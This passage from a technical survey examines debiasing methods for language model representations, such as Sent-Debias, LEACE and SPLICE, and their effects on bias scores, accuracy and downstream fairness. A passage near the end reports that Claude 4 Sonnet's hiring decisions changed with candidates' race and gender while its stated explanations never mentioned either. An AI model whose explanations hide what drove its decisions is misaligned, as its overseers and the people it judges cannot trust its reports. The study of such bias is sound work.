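| French | 16.94 | 16.11 | 9.44 |
| German | 11.39 | 11.67 | 6.94 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.11 | 7.78 |

In the original space, Sent-Debias helped a little in English and hardly at all in the other languages. Each sample has 40 items, so one item changes the score by 2.5 points, and the researchers treat only deviations above 12.5 points as significant. The English score improved by 2.78 points, which is about ten of the 360 answers averaged.

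The shared space gave much lower scores in the other three languages, but it is unclear how much of this comes from removing bias. The main comparison has no control in which the vectors pass through the autoencoder without projection. Compressing them to 128 dimensions probably discards information the model needs for its predictions, and worse predictions can also bring the score closer to 50.

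Translation can also change which stereotype a sentence pair tests. One English pair compares Greg and Cynthia as successful marijuana entrepreneurs, but the German version describes them only as successful entrepreneurs. A difference between the English and German scores therefore need not reflect a difference in the model.

### Why a good score does not prove a fair model

Liang et al. and Meade et al. both warn that these tests can detect bias but cannot prove its absence. A test covers only the stereotypes its creators thought of, and those in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs come from crowd workers in North America. Even when a test covers a stereotype, opposite associations can cancel out, as they seem to in some of BERT's SEAT scores.

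On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a model that chooses at random gets a perfect score of 50, so a debiasing method can improve the score simply by damaging the model. The BabyLM study found that measured bias correlated strongly with ability (0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones), so a method that makes a model less capable will tend to lower its bias score too.

Drechsel and Herbold fine-tuned RoBERTa on a small pronoun task, without any debiasing. Its StereoSet score fell from 66.82 to 50.33 and its average SEAT score from 0.63 to 0.10, close to the ideal values of 50 and 0. But the model probably had not learned the task. Its accuracy was 63.46%, and most models in the experiment had either that accuracy or 36.54%. These two figures add up to 100%, as one would expect if the models gave the same answer to every question.

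A model that is biased in a new way can also score better on the tests. Drechsel and Herbold deliberately biased one set of models towards women and another towards men. The two sets had average ranks of 0.36 and 0.32, better than the 0.17 of the unmodified models. This may be partly because a constant preference for one gender cancels out on StereoSet. A model that always favours "she" chooses the stereotype for nurses and the anti-stereotype for mechanics, so its score is close to 50.

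Some words appear both in the test and in the list that defines the bias direction, so a lower score could mean only that the projection works for the words used to estimate it. In the religion tests that Meade and colleagues used, the Christian terms are "cross", "church", "bible", "christian", "christianity" and "priest", and all except "cross" are also in the list for Sent-Debias. The list also includes five of the six Jewish terms and four of the six Muslim terms, and a fifth Muslim term differs only in spelling ("koran" and "quran").

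This overlap did not guarantee low scores. On the two tests that compare Christian and Muslim terms, Sent-Debias lowered BERT's scores only from 0.744 to 0.728 and from 1.009 to 0.985, possibly because a single direction cannot capture the differences among three religions.

The gender tests with names are a fairer check, because Meade and colleagues' list of gender words contains no names. In BERT, all three of these scores fell by about half or more but stayed well above zero, while two of the three scores for general gender terms moved away from zero. Removing a direction estimated from words like "he" and "she" therefore also affects associations with names. This is some of the best evidence in these tests that Sent-Debias removes more than the difference between the listed words.

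## Effects on task accuracy and language modelling

Subtracting a bias direction can also remove information that a task needs. How much performance drops depends largely on whether the model is fine-tuned after debiasing. Fine-tuned models lose almost no accuracy, whereas GPT-2, with its weights left fixed, becomes far worse at predicting words.

### A classifier on debiased vectors

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each task, removed the gender direction, and then trained a linear classifier on the debiased vectors. For ELMo, they passed the debiased token vectors to a recurrent network.

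| Encoder and task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (SST-2) | 92.7 | 89.1 | −3.6 |
| BERT, grammaticality (CoLA) | 57.6 | 55.4 | −2.2 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 91.3 | 90.6 | −0.7 |
| ELMo, film reviews (SST-2) | 89.6 | 90.0 | +0.4 |
| ELMo, grammaticality (CoLA) | 39.1 | 37.1 | −2.0 |

SST-2 and QNLI scores are percentages of correct answers. The usual score for CoLA is a correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100.

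Liang and colleagues describe the accuracy losses as a small decrease of 1–3%, but BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell by 3.6 points. The share of reviews it misclassified rose by about half, from 7.3% to 10.9%.

"Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" attributes BERT's drop in accuracy on SST-2 to a correlation between labels and gender in sentiment datasets, which would make a classifier without gender information do worse. If so, ELMo should have lost accuracy too, but it gained slightly. The paper cites a study of bias in two hundred sentiment analysis systems, which isn't direct evidence about the labels in SST-2.

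Liang and colleagues suggest that debiasing hurts performance on CoLA because it can create a mismatch between a pronoun and its context. For example, a classifier needs gender information to detect the error in "The man hurt herself". The similar losses for BERT and ELMo fit this explanation. If it is correct, the new errors should occur mainly in sentences with gendered words, but Liang and colleagues don't break down the errors.

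Another possibility is that the estimated bias direction contains information the task uses. After fine-tuning on film reviews, BERT's vectors presumably differ mainly in how positive the review is. Almost any change to a sentence, including a gender swap, may then move its vector partly along that axis. With CoLA, faulty swaps such as "I saw his" would add a difference in grammaticality to the pairs. The paper does not report the angle between the bias direction and the original classifier's weights, which would help check this. It also does not report the effect of removing a random direction, which would show how much of the accuracy loss is related to gender.

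### Fine-tuning after debiasing

Meade and colleagues reversed the order, debiasing the pretrained models for gender and then fine-tuning them. They tested them on GLUE, a set of nine language understanding tasks that includes the three above, and averaged the results over three training runs. The last two columns leave out one task, WNLI, for reasons given below.

| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after | Without WNLI, before | Without WNLI, after |
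|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.74 | 77.81 | 82.00 | 82.03 |
| ALBERT | 79.10 | 78.46 | 83.59 | 83.28 |
| RoBERTa | 81.28 | 81.40 | 84.40 | 84.54 |
| GPT-2 | 73.01 | 72.63 | 76.74 | 76.90 |

The 0.38-point drop in GPT-2's average score comes entirely from WNLI, which has only 71 validation questions. Over the three runs, GPT-2's correct answers on WNLI fell from 92 to 82 out of 213, or from 43% to 38%. Both scores are below the 56% that RoBERTa got, probably by giving the same answer to every question. On the other eight tasks, GPT-2 improved slightly on average. INLP's apparent reduction of BERT's average score, from 77.74 to 76.76, also disappears without WNLI.

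A near-zero drop in task performance does not show that the projection preserved everything the tasks need. Meade and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning helps a model relearn essential information that debiasing removed. Suppose a projection deletes the first entry of each vector, and that male and female sentences start at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Both become $(0, 0)$. If fine-tuning shifts the encoder's outputs to $(1, 0.2)$ and $(-1, -0.2)$, the projected vectors are $(0, 0.2)$ and $(0, -0.2)$. A classifier can then recover the gender by giving the second entry a large weight, with the projection still in place.

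Training favours this shift whenever gender helps to predict the labels. Alternatively, the tasks may never have required gender information, or the classifier may have used gender information in directions that the projection left unchanged. GLUE scores cannot distinguish these explanations. Doing so would require probing the vectors for gender before and after fine-tuning, and even that would not show whether the model's decisions had become fairer.

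### Word prediction

A model with fixed weights cannot adapt to the missing direction. Meade and colleagues tested this case by measuring perplexity on a tenth of WikiText-2. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so its pseudo-perplexity hides one token at a time and uses the words on both sides. This is a much easier task, so the two models' figures are not comparable with each other.

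The last two columns give the share of StereoSet items for which the model preferred a meaningful completion to nonsense.

| Gender debiasing | BERT pseudo-perplexity | GPT-2 perplexity | BERT, meaningful | GPT-2, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.469 | 30.158 | 84.17% | 91.01% |
| Sent-Debias | 4.483 | 65.493 | 84.20% | 87.43% |
| INLP | 6.152 | 42.534 | 80.63% | 91.62% |
| Data swapping | 4.096 | 35.343 | 83.08% | 90.36% |
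| Self-Debias | 5.494 | 31.909 | 84.09% | 89.07% |

Sent-Debias barely affected BERT but more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity. Meade and colleagues do not test why, but their results rule out some explanations. The number of deleted dimensions cannot be the main reason, since INLP used ten classifiers on GPT-2 and raised its perplexity less. Projection can also harm BERT, since INLP raised its pseudo-perplexity by 38%.

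The loss of gender information also cannot account for most of the increase. The average natural-log probability per token fell by 0.78. If 3% of the tokens were gendered words and only their predictions suffered, the log probability of each would have to fall by about 26 on average, which means dividing its probability by more than 100 billion. The edit must therefore have made the model worse at predicting ordinary words.

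Subtracting a race or religion direction from GPT-2's last hidden state barely changed the share of meaningful completions, which went from 91.01% to 91.38% for race and 90.53% for religion. The greater harm from debiasing for gender therefore seems to come from something about the estimated gender direction.

GPT-2's hidden states may have a large component along this direction in every context, even when the text isn't about gender. Since GPT-2 scores a word $v$ by the dot product of its hidden state $h$ and the word's vector $e_v$, removing the direction $g$ changes the score by $-(h \cdot g)(g \cdot e_v)$. If $h \cdot g$ is always about 5 and $g \cdot e_v$ is 0.2 for some word, that word's score drops by about 1 in every context, and its odds against a word with no component along $g$ fall by a factor of about 2.7. BERT passes its last hidden state through another trained layer before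 scoring words, and that layer may depend less on the direction.

GPT-2's perplexity may have risen because zeroing the component also removed its average value, a constant offset. Affine editing would test this, since it sets the component to its average instead of zero. If perplexity returned to about 30, the loss of the offset would be the cause. This explanation is plausible because the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers after zeroing but not after affine editing.

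The same edit that doubled GPT-2's perplexity hardly changed its GLUE scores. Fine-tuning may have repaired much of the damage, or the GLUE tasks may not require whatever the model lost.

### A learned filter instead of a subtraction

In *FairFil*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021) replaced the subtraction with a small neural network that turns BERT's sentence vector into a debiased one. They trained it on the same five text collections as Sent-Debias, using the same gender words.

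For each sentence, they made a gender-swapped copy and passed both through the filter, giving outputs $d_i$ and $d_i'$. With a learned similarity score $s$ and a batch of $N$ sentences, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s(d_i, d_i')}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s(d_i, d_j')}.$$

The first term in the filter's training objective rewards each output for matching its own gender-swapped copy better than it matches the copies of other sentences. Information about topic helps with this because the topic is the same in both versions, but information about gender does not. The filter therefore learns to keep the topic and discard the gender. A second term penalises any remaining information about the gendered word.

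FairFil lowered pretrained BERT's average SEAT score from 0.354 to 0.150, while Sent-Debias lowered it to 0.256. FairFil also lost less accuracy than Liang and colleagues reported for Sent-Debias. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a learned filter preserves more meaning than subtracting a PCA direction.

However, they fitted the filter to pretrained BERT and then fine-tuned BERT with the filter in place. They call the comparison fair because the filter stays fixed during fine-tuning. But BERT can adapt to the filter during fine-tuning, whereas Liang and colleagues applied their projection afterwards. Meade and colleagues also debiased BERT before fine-tuning, so their results are a closer comparison. Each column gives the change from that study's own BERT without debiasing.

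| Task | Sent-Debias after fine-tuning (Liang and colleagues) | Sent-Debias before fine-tuning (Meade and colleagues) | FairFil before fine-tuning (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −3.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| CoLA | −2.2 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| QNLI | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

When BERT can adapt to both methods, Sent-Debias no longer seems to reduce accuracy more than FairFil does, and may reduce it less. This comparison is also imperfect, because Meade and colleagues used a longer word list and different text to estimate the bias direction. Still, the order of the steps could explain all of FairFil's apparent advantage in accuracy.

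### Removing source and language from document vectors

Many current applications compare document vectors directly, for example to find similar texts, without fine-tuning the encoder or training a classifier. In this setting, removing a direction can considerably improve the results.

In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's source or language from the outputs of ten embedding models. These encoders are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, but they also tend to place texts from the same source close together, whatever their topic.

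Suppose that sharing a topic adds 0.3 to the dot product of two documents, and that each document also has a component of +0.5 or −0.5 depending on its source. Two newspaper articles on different topics then score 0.25, while a newspaper article and a bill on the same topic score $0.3 - 0.25 = 0.05$. A search for documents related to the newspaper article therefore ranks the unrelated article above the related bill. Without the source component, the scores are 0 and 0.3. A trained classifier could learn to ignore this component, but a plain similarity score always includes it.

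In one test, each model searched for the Italian summary of a Swiss court decision using the German one, or the reverse. The multilingual model E5-large ranked the right summary first in 17.5% of cases before language removal and 82.6% after. In another test, Fan and colleagues grouped congressional bills and newspaper articles into 21 clusters and compared these with human topic labels. For the GIST-small model, the share of documents that had their cluster's most common label rose from 38.0% to 54.9% after removal. Removal had less effect where the sources were similar in style or the model already performed well.

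Fan and colleagues tested the fitted projections with two models on unrelated search and similarity tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. Scores have a maximum of 1, and none fell by more than 0.01. This shows that removing a few directions does little harm to tasks that don't need them. The researchers did not test tasks for which source or language is useful.

A simpler baseline gave a very different result. When Fan and colleagues removed the first principal component of all the document vectors, MiniLM's score on a contract search task collapsed from 0.656 to 0.018. They present this as an advantage of LEACE over PCA. (Sent-Debias also uses PCA, but on differences within pairs.)

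*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that removing only a few principal components generally had small effects on unseen tasks. Even removing about 20 lowered legal search scores by only 0.006 to 0.017. The near-total failure in the earlier study therefore probably has some cause other than the loss of one dimension.

Kiepura and colleagues mainly aimed to remove source or language information without knowing each document's label. One of their methods clusters the vectors and gives LEACE the cluster numbers in place of real labels. The table shows how often the matching document appeared in the first ten search results.

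| Documents and model | No removal | Clusters as labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries in three languages, E5-small | 49.2% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, E5-small | 62.6% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, MiniLM | 69.7% | 71.5% | 74.9% |

The Swiss documents clustered by language, so labels added nothing. MiniLM's clusters barely matched the sources, and the method helped little. On the Swiss data, removing one principal component gave 89.7% and removing two gave 96.8%, which confirms that three groups can require two directions.

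Removing more directions sometimes gave worse results. A method that removed 32 directions hid the source of political documents from a linear probe better than a clustering method did. But only 26.3% of the documents then belonged to their cluster's most common topic, compared with 32.0% for the clustering method and 24.2% with no removal. Removing 32 directions also lowered scores on unseen legal search tasks by 0.007 to 0.020. For Sent-Debias, this is a reason to keep $k$ as small as the number of groups allows.

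### When removal must cost accuracy

Language is an ideal attribute to remove from representations of translated court summaries because their content does not depend on it. Gender is often correlated with what a task predicts. If most professors in a dataset are men, gender helps to predict who is a professor, and perfect linear erasure of gender limits how accurately that can be predicted.

Let $y$ be the task label, $z$ the attribute and $\rho$ the correlation between them. After linear erasure, no linear function of the vectors has any covariance with $z$. A linear prediction $\hat y$ therefore leaves the whole covariance between $y$ and $z$ in its error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

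$$\operatorname{Var}(y - \hat y) \;\ge\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y, z)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(z)} = \rho^2 \operatorname{Var}(y).$$

Suppose that half of the people are men, and that 90% of the men and 10% of the women are professors. The correlation between gender and being a professor is then 0.8, so at least 64% of the variation in the profession label remains unexplained, however good the original vectors were. If the two were uncorrelated, the minimum would be zero.

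This limit concerns squared error, so accuracy may fall by less. It also applies only to complete linear erasure. Sent-Debias estimates its direction from swapped sentences and usually leaves part of the average difference between men and women in natural text, which a classifier can still use. This incomplete removal weakens its protection against bias but can also reduce the loss in task performance.

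A loss of this kind is not always undesirable. A classifier that relies on gender does well as long as new data have the same imbalance, but makes more mistakes about female professors and men in other jobs. Holstege and colleagues therefore varied the association between gender and being a professor in the training data, and tested on data without it. Their method, SPLICE, tries to protect the task while still achieving linear erasure. It looks for a projection $P$ that satisfies

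$$P\,\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\operatorname{Cov}(x, y) = \operatorname{Cov}(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the sentence vector. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it chooses the one that changes the vectors least.

For example, let the covariance with gender point along $a = (1, 0)$ and the covariance with the task along $b = (0.8, 0.6)$. Ordinary projection turns $b$ into $(0, 0.6)$, shrinking the task signal to 60% of its length. SPLICE writes each vector as a multiple of $a$ plus a multiple of $b$ and deletes only the multiple of $a$, which leaves $b$ unchanged. If the two covariances point in the same direction, no projection can remove the first and preserve the second.

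A new linear classifier can make up for the shrinkage in the ordinary projection by using larger weights, so SPLICE and LEACE give the same predictions after retraining without a penalty on large weights. When Holstege and colleagues used such a penalty, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE grew as gender and profession became more closely associated. SPLICE was also more accurate for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. SPLICE cannot avoid the minimum error derived above, but it makes the remaining information easier to use.

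The choice of projection matters more in a language model whose last layer stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues measured how a word's gender stereotype and its factual gender each affect the choice between "he" and "she" in Llama models. The figures below are the factors by which the odds of "he" multiply when the stereotype or factual score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect. SAL removes the covariance with the attribute by orthogonal projection.

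| Projection | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the stereotype's effect, but perpendicular projection, the operation that Sent-Debias uses, weakened the effect of factual gender the most. SPLICE preserved more of that effect in Llama 3, but in Llama 2 it made the effect much stronger than it was originally. Preserving a covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same. Holstege and colleagues also warn that SPLICE can distort the vectors and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

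## Effects on unequal treatment in downstream decisions

The practical aim of debiasing is to make decisions fairer, such as whom a program recommends for a job. Researchers measure unequal treatment in these decisions mainly by the true positive rate gap and counterfactual fairness. In the most direct test, Sent-Debias made classifiers much less sensitive to words like "he" and "she" but did not reduce the true positive rate gap.

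### The two measures

Suppose a classifier reads biographies with the job title removed and has to name each person's occupation. Its true positive rate for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons it labels as surgeons. The true positive rate gap is the difference between this rate for men and for women:

$$\left|\,P(\hat y = \text{surgeon} \mid \text{male surgeon}) - P(\hat y = \text{surgeon} \mid \text{female surgeon})\,\right|.$$

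With many occupations, researchers usually average the gaps.

Counterfactual fairness, in the sense used here, means that a decision stays the same when someone swaps only the gender words. Let $x_i'$ be the gender-swapped copy of biography $x_i$, and let $p(x_i)$ be the probability the classifier gives to the person's true occupation. The counterfactual score for $N$ biographies is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,p(x_i) - p(x_i')\,\right|,$$

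and zero is ideal.

A classifier can satisfy either measure and fail the other. Take 100 male and 100 female surgeons whose biographies differ as follows:

| The biography mentions | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| operations | 80 | 60 |
| a hospital but no operations | 0 | 20 |
| neither | 20 | 20 |

A classifier that uses only mentions of operations recognises 80% of the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Its counterfactual score is 0 because it doesn't use pronouns, so swapping them doesn't change its predictions.

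Suppose the classifier also accepts any biography that contains "she" and mentions a hospital. It then recognises 80% of both groups, so the gap disappears. But changing "she" to "he" in the 20 biographies that mention only a hospital makes the classifier reject them. That changes 20 of 200 decisions, a counterfactual score of 0.10.

### Debiased word vectors in an occupation classifier

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested whether Hard-Debias makes an occupation classifier fairer. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. A recurrent network predicted each person's occupation from their biography, using fixed GloVe vectors to represent the words.

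They compared standard Hard-Debias, which keeps the gender component of words like "she", with a stronger version. Strong debiasing projects the gender direction out of every word and then gives both words of each listed pair the same vector, so the network receives the same input for "he" and "she". Another alternative, scrubbing, deletes gendered words from the text. After training each network, they fitted a probe to predict the person's gender from the network's sentence representation.

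| Input | Occupation accuracy | True positive rate gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-Debias | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Projection of all words only | 81.5% | 0.103 | not reported |
| Equalizing word pairs only | 81.7% | 0.080 | not reported |

Hard-Debias made the gap about 30% larger. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. In ordinary GloVe vectors, the gender components of these words vary widely and mask the clearer signal from words like "she". Hard-Debias removes this noise, which makes the person's gender easier to detect.

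Sent-Debias is closest to the projection-only row, because it projects every sentence and leaves out the equalize step. That row also shows a larger gap than plain GloVe. Prost and colleagues suspect that projection alone leaves too much information in explicitly gendered words, since "he" and "she" still differ in other directions. The comparison is loose because Sent-Debias edits the finished sentence vector rather than each word. The increase of 0.012 could also be noise, since Prost and colleagues give no margins of error.

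After strong debiasing, the network no longer responds to swaps between the listed words, yet about three quarters of the original gap remains. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from other differences between men's and women's biographies, including any names or gendered words missing from the lists. The gender probe still reached 66% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender.

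### Whether bias scores predict unequal treatment

Building a whole system to test its decisions takes much more work than computing an intrinsic score such as WEAT. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined whether WEAT can replace such a test. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and varied the vectors' bias, either by removing up to 5% of the training data (stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences) or by moving certain word vectors closer together or further apart after training.

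They then used each set of vectors in systems that work out whom an English pronoun refers to and systems that detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each system, they measured how recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) differed between groups.

Across hundreds of models, WEAT did not correlate reliably with bias in downstream tasks. In the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec embeddings but absent for fastText, even though this task and WEAT both rely on career words and so should agree best. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap when the vectors were moved and negatively when training sentences were removed. Even before any modification, the direction of the bias depended on the embedding algorithm. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech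 aimed at men than at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out projection methods because they expected these methods to change WEAT scores without changing decisions. Their study therefore does not directly test Hard-Debias or Sent-Debias. The methods they chose seemed more likely to change both WEAT scores and decisions, but they still found no dependable link between the two.

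Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, extended the question to BERT and its relatives. They took seven pretrained models and debiased each with data swapping, with dropout and with Context-Debias, which trains the encoder to make the vectors of words like "nurse" perpendicular to those of gendered words. Including the originals, this gave 28 models. They scored these on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a third intrinsic test, AULA, and then on three tasks:

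- predicting occupations from Bias in Bios, scored by the true positive rate gap;
- rating the similarity of sentences such as "A man is walking" and "A nurse is walking", to see whether the rating changes when "man" becomes "woman";
- judging whether "The accountant ate a bagel" implies that a man or a woman ate it, which it does not.

Debiasing reduced the intrinsic scores and the bias in similarity ratings, but tended to increase bias on the other two tasks. Kaneko and colleagues compared the models' rankings on the different measures, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. After fine-tuning, only one of the nine correlations between an intrinsic test and a task was statistically significant, the 0.38 between StereoSet and sentence similarity. For the occupation gap, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.24.

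### Relearning bias during fine-tuning

Kaneko and colleagues also measured bias in two of the models and their debiased versions every 500 steps during fine-tuning. Bias scores rose in both the original and debiased models, so the researchers conclude that models relearn bias from the task data. Both the text and the labels can contain stereotypes, for instance if someone marks "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking".

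A rising bias score is, by itself, weak evidence of relearning. An untrained classifier that gives every biography the same occupation has no true positive rate gap, so the gap can grow simply because the classifier starts to distinguish occupations. Some debiased models were more biased than their originals even early in fine-tuning, which is more telling.

All three training sets contained more masculine than feminine words, and the number of models that became more biased rose with this imbalance. But the more imbalanced sets were also larger (5,700, 251,000 and 392,700 examples), so the amount of training could explain the pattern equally well.

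Kaneko and colleagues present their results as contradicting *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020). They describe that study as using one model and two gender datasets to argue that fine-tuning does not affect debiased models. Jin and colleagues did use a single model, RoBERTa, but they used six datasets. Two concerned gender, and the other four concerned false alarms in hate speech and toxicity detection, either for sentences that mention groups such as Muslims or for text in African American English. They also made a weaker claim, that some of the benefit of debiasing survives fine-tuning.

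Their method also differs in that it first fine-tunes the model on one task while penalising bias, then fine-tunes it again on the final task without the penalty. In one experiment, they used half of a hate speech collection for each stage and tested the model on template sentences that mention various groups. The score measures how unevenly false alarms fall on these groups, so a lower score is better.

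| Training | Disparity in false alarms |
|---|---|
| Final stage only, no mitigation | 21.5 |
| Both stages, no mitigation | 17.7 |
| Both stages, mitigation in the earlier stage | 10.0 |
| Final stage only, with mitigation | 4.8 |

Earlier mitigation still helped, but less than mitigation during the final training. On the collection's own test sentences, it reduced the disparity only from 37.4 to 34.3, a difference about as large as the margins of error.

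The two studies are compatible because Jin and colleagues reduced a specific unfairness in decisions and then trained on similar decisions, whereas Kaneko and colleagues started with general-purpose debiasing that may never have affected the decisions in question. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that mitigating bias in a pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data is more promising.

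### Sent-Debias on biographies and online comments

Kaneko and colleagues did not test Sent-Debias. Their three methods change the encoder's weights, and fine-tuning can overwrite that change, whereas the projection in Sent-Debias is a separate operation that can stay in place.

In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues compared Sent-Debias with Context-Debias and data swapping on the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT. They debiased each pretrained model, then fine-tuned it either to predict occupations among the seven most female and seven most male professions in Bias in Bios, or to recognise toxic comments from an online platform. They repeated each experiment on ten splits of the data.

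| Model and task | Measure | No debiasing | Context-Debias | Data swapping | Sent-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, occupations | True positive rate gap | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| | Counterfactual score | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| ALBERT, occupations | True positive rate gap | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
| | Counterfactual score | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.007 |
| BERT, toxicity | True positive rate gap | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
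| | Counterfactual score | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.069 |
| ALBERT, toxicity | True positive rate gap | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.078 | 0.102 |
| | Counterfactual score | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.064 |

Sent-Debias was the only one of the three methods to improve the counterfactual score significantly. For occupations, it reduced the effect of swapping gender words by more than 85%. No method significantly improved the true positive rate gap, which has margins of 0.02 to 0.05. With Sent-Debias, the gap for toxic comments grew in both models, though this could be chance. Some of the ALBERT runs seem to have failed, because accuracy on comments about women fell from 89% to 77% and varied widely between splits.

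Tokpo and colleagues point out that Sent-Debias removes gender from the sentence representation rather than from individual words. The projection comes directly before the linear classifier, so no later layer can rebuild what it removes. If swapping the gender in a sentence moves its vector mainly along the removed direction, the classifier receives almost the same vector for both versions.

The true positive rate gap also depends on other content in the biographies. In the surgeon example, 80 men's biographies mention operations, but only 60 women's do. As explained earlier, a direction estimated from swapped pairs mostly misses such differences, so subtracting it leaves them in place. Simai and colleagues similarly warn that concept erasure in general "is not a fairness guarantee" because an attribute can be entangled with content the task needs.

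On toxicity, more than 40% of the original sensitivity to swaps remained. Fine-tuning may have moved some gender information into directions that the projection does not remove, or the original direction may have fitted informal comments less well.

Tokpo and colleagues also found that much gender information remained in the debiased models. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of gendered words and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "mechanic". For BERT, Sent-Debias lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while the average distance of its predicted probabilities from 50% fell from 20 percentage points to 2. The stereotype signal was much weaker but almost as accurate, and a later classifier could amplify it with larger weights.

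Changing the task's training data worked at least as well as Sent-Debias. When Tokpo and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every training example, BERT without any other debiasing had a counterfactual score of 0.008 on occupations and 0.010 on toxicity. The true positive rate gaps were 0.122 and 0.027, both lower than with Sent-Debias. Adding Sent-Debias lowered the counterfactual scores to 0.003 and 0.006.

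### Hiring decisions by large language models

Karvonen and Marks based their hiring tests on 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns to signal that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman. A language model decided whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With a simple prompt, the four open models tested showed differences of less than 2 percentage points. The gaps of up to 12 points reported earlier appeared when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. They consistently favoured Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, adding Meta's description raised the difference between Black and white candidates from 2 to 11 points. Differences of 6 to 9 points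 appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the bias.

Asking these commercial models to explain their reasoning first removed the difference, but it returned when they were told to be selective. Their explanations did not reveal it. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's identity, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé under two names, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing a military background that showed discipline, and rejected "Todd Baker", partly citing experience that was mostly in government and the military.

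Affine editing then brought the gaps in the four open models below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The method differs from Sent-Debias at nearly every step:

| | Sent-Debias | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | PCA on differences within sentence pairs | difference between group averages, rescaled |
| New value along the direction | zero | midpoint between the groups |
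| Place of the edit | final sentence vector | every token at every layer |
| Training afterwards | a new classifier, sometimes the encoder too | none |

Kaneko and colleagues describe models relearning the bias during later training, which cannot happen here because there is no later training. Karvonen and Marks did not vary these choices one at a time in the hiring tests, so the relative importance of each choice is unknown.

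The cost varied between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

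Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. If the race and gender gaps were both 12 points and simply added up, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would increase the average by only 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general, which matters to an employer even if the model treats all groups alike.

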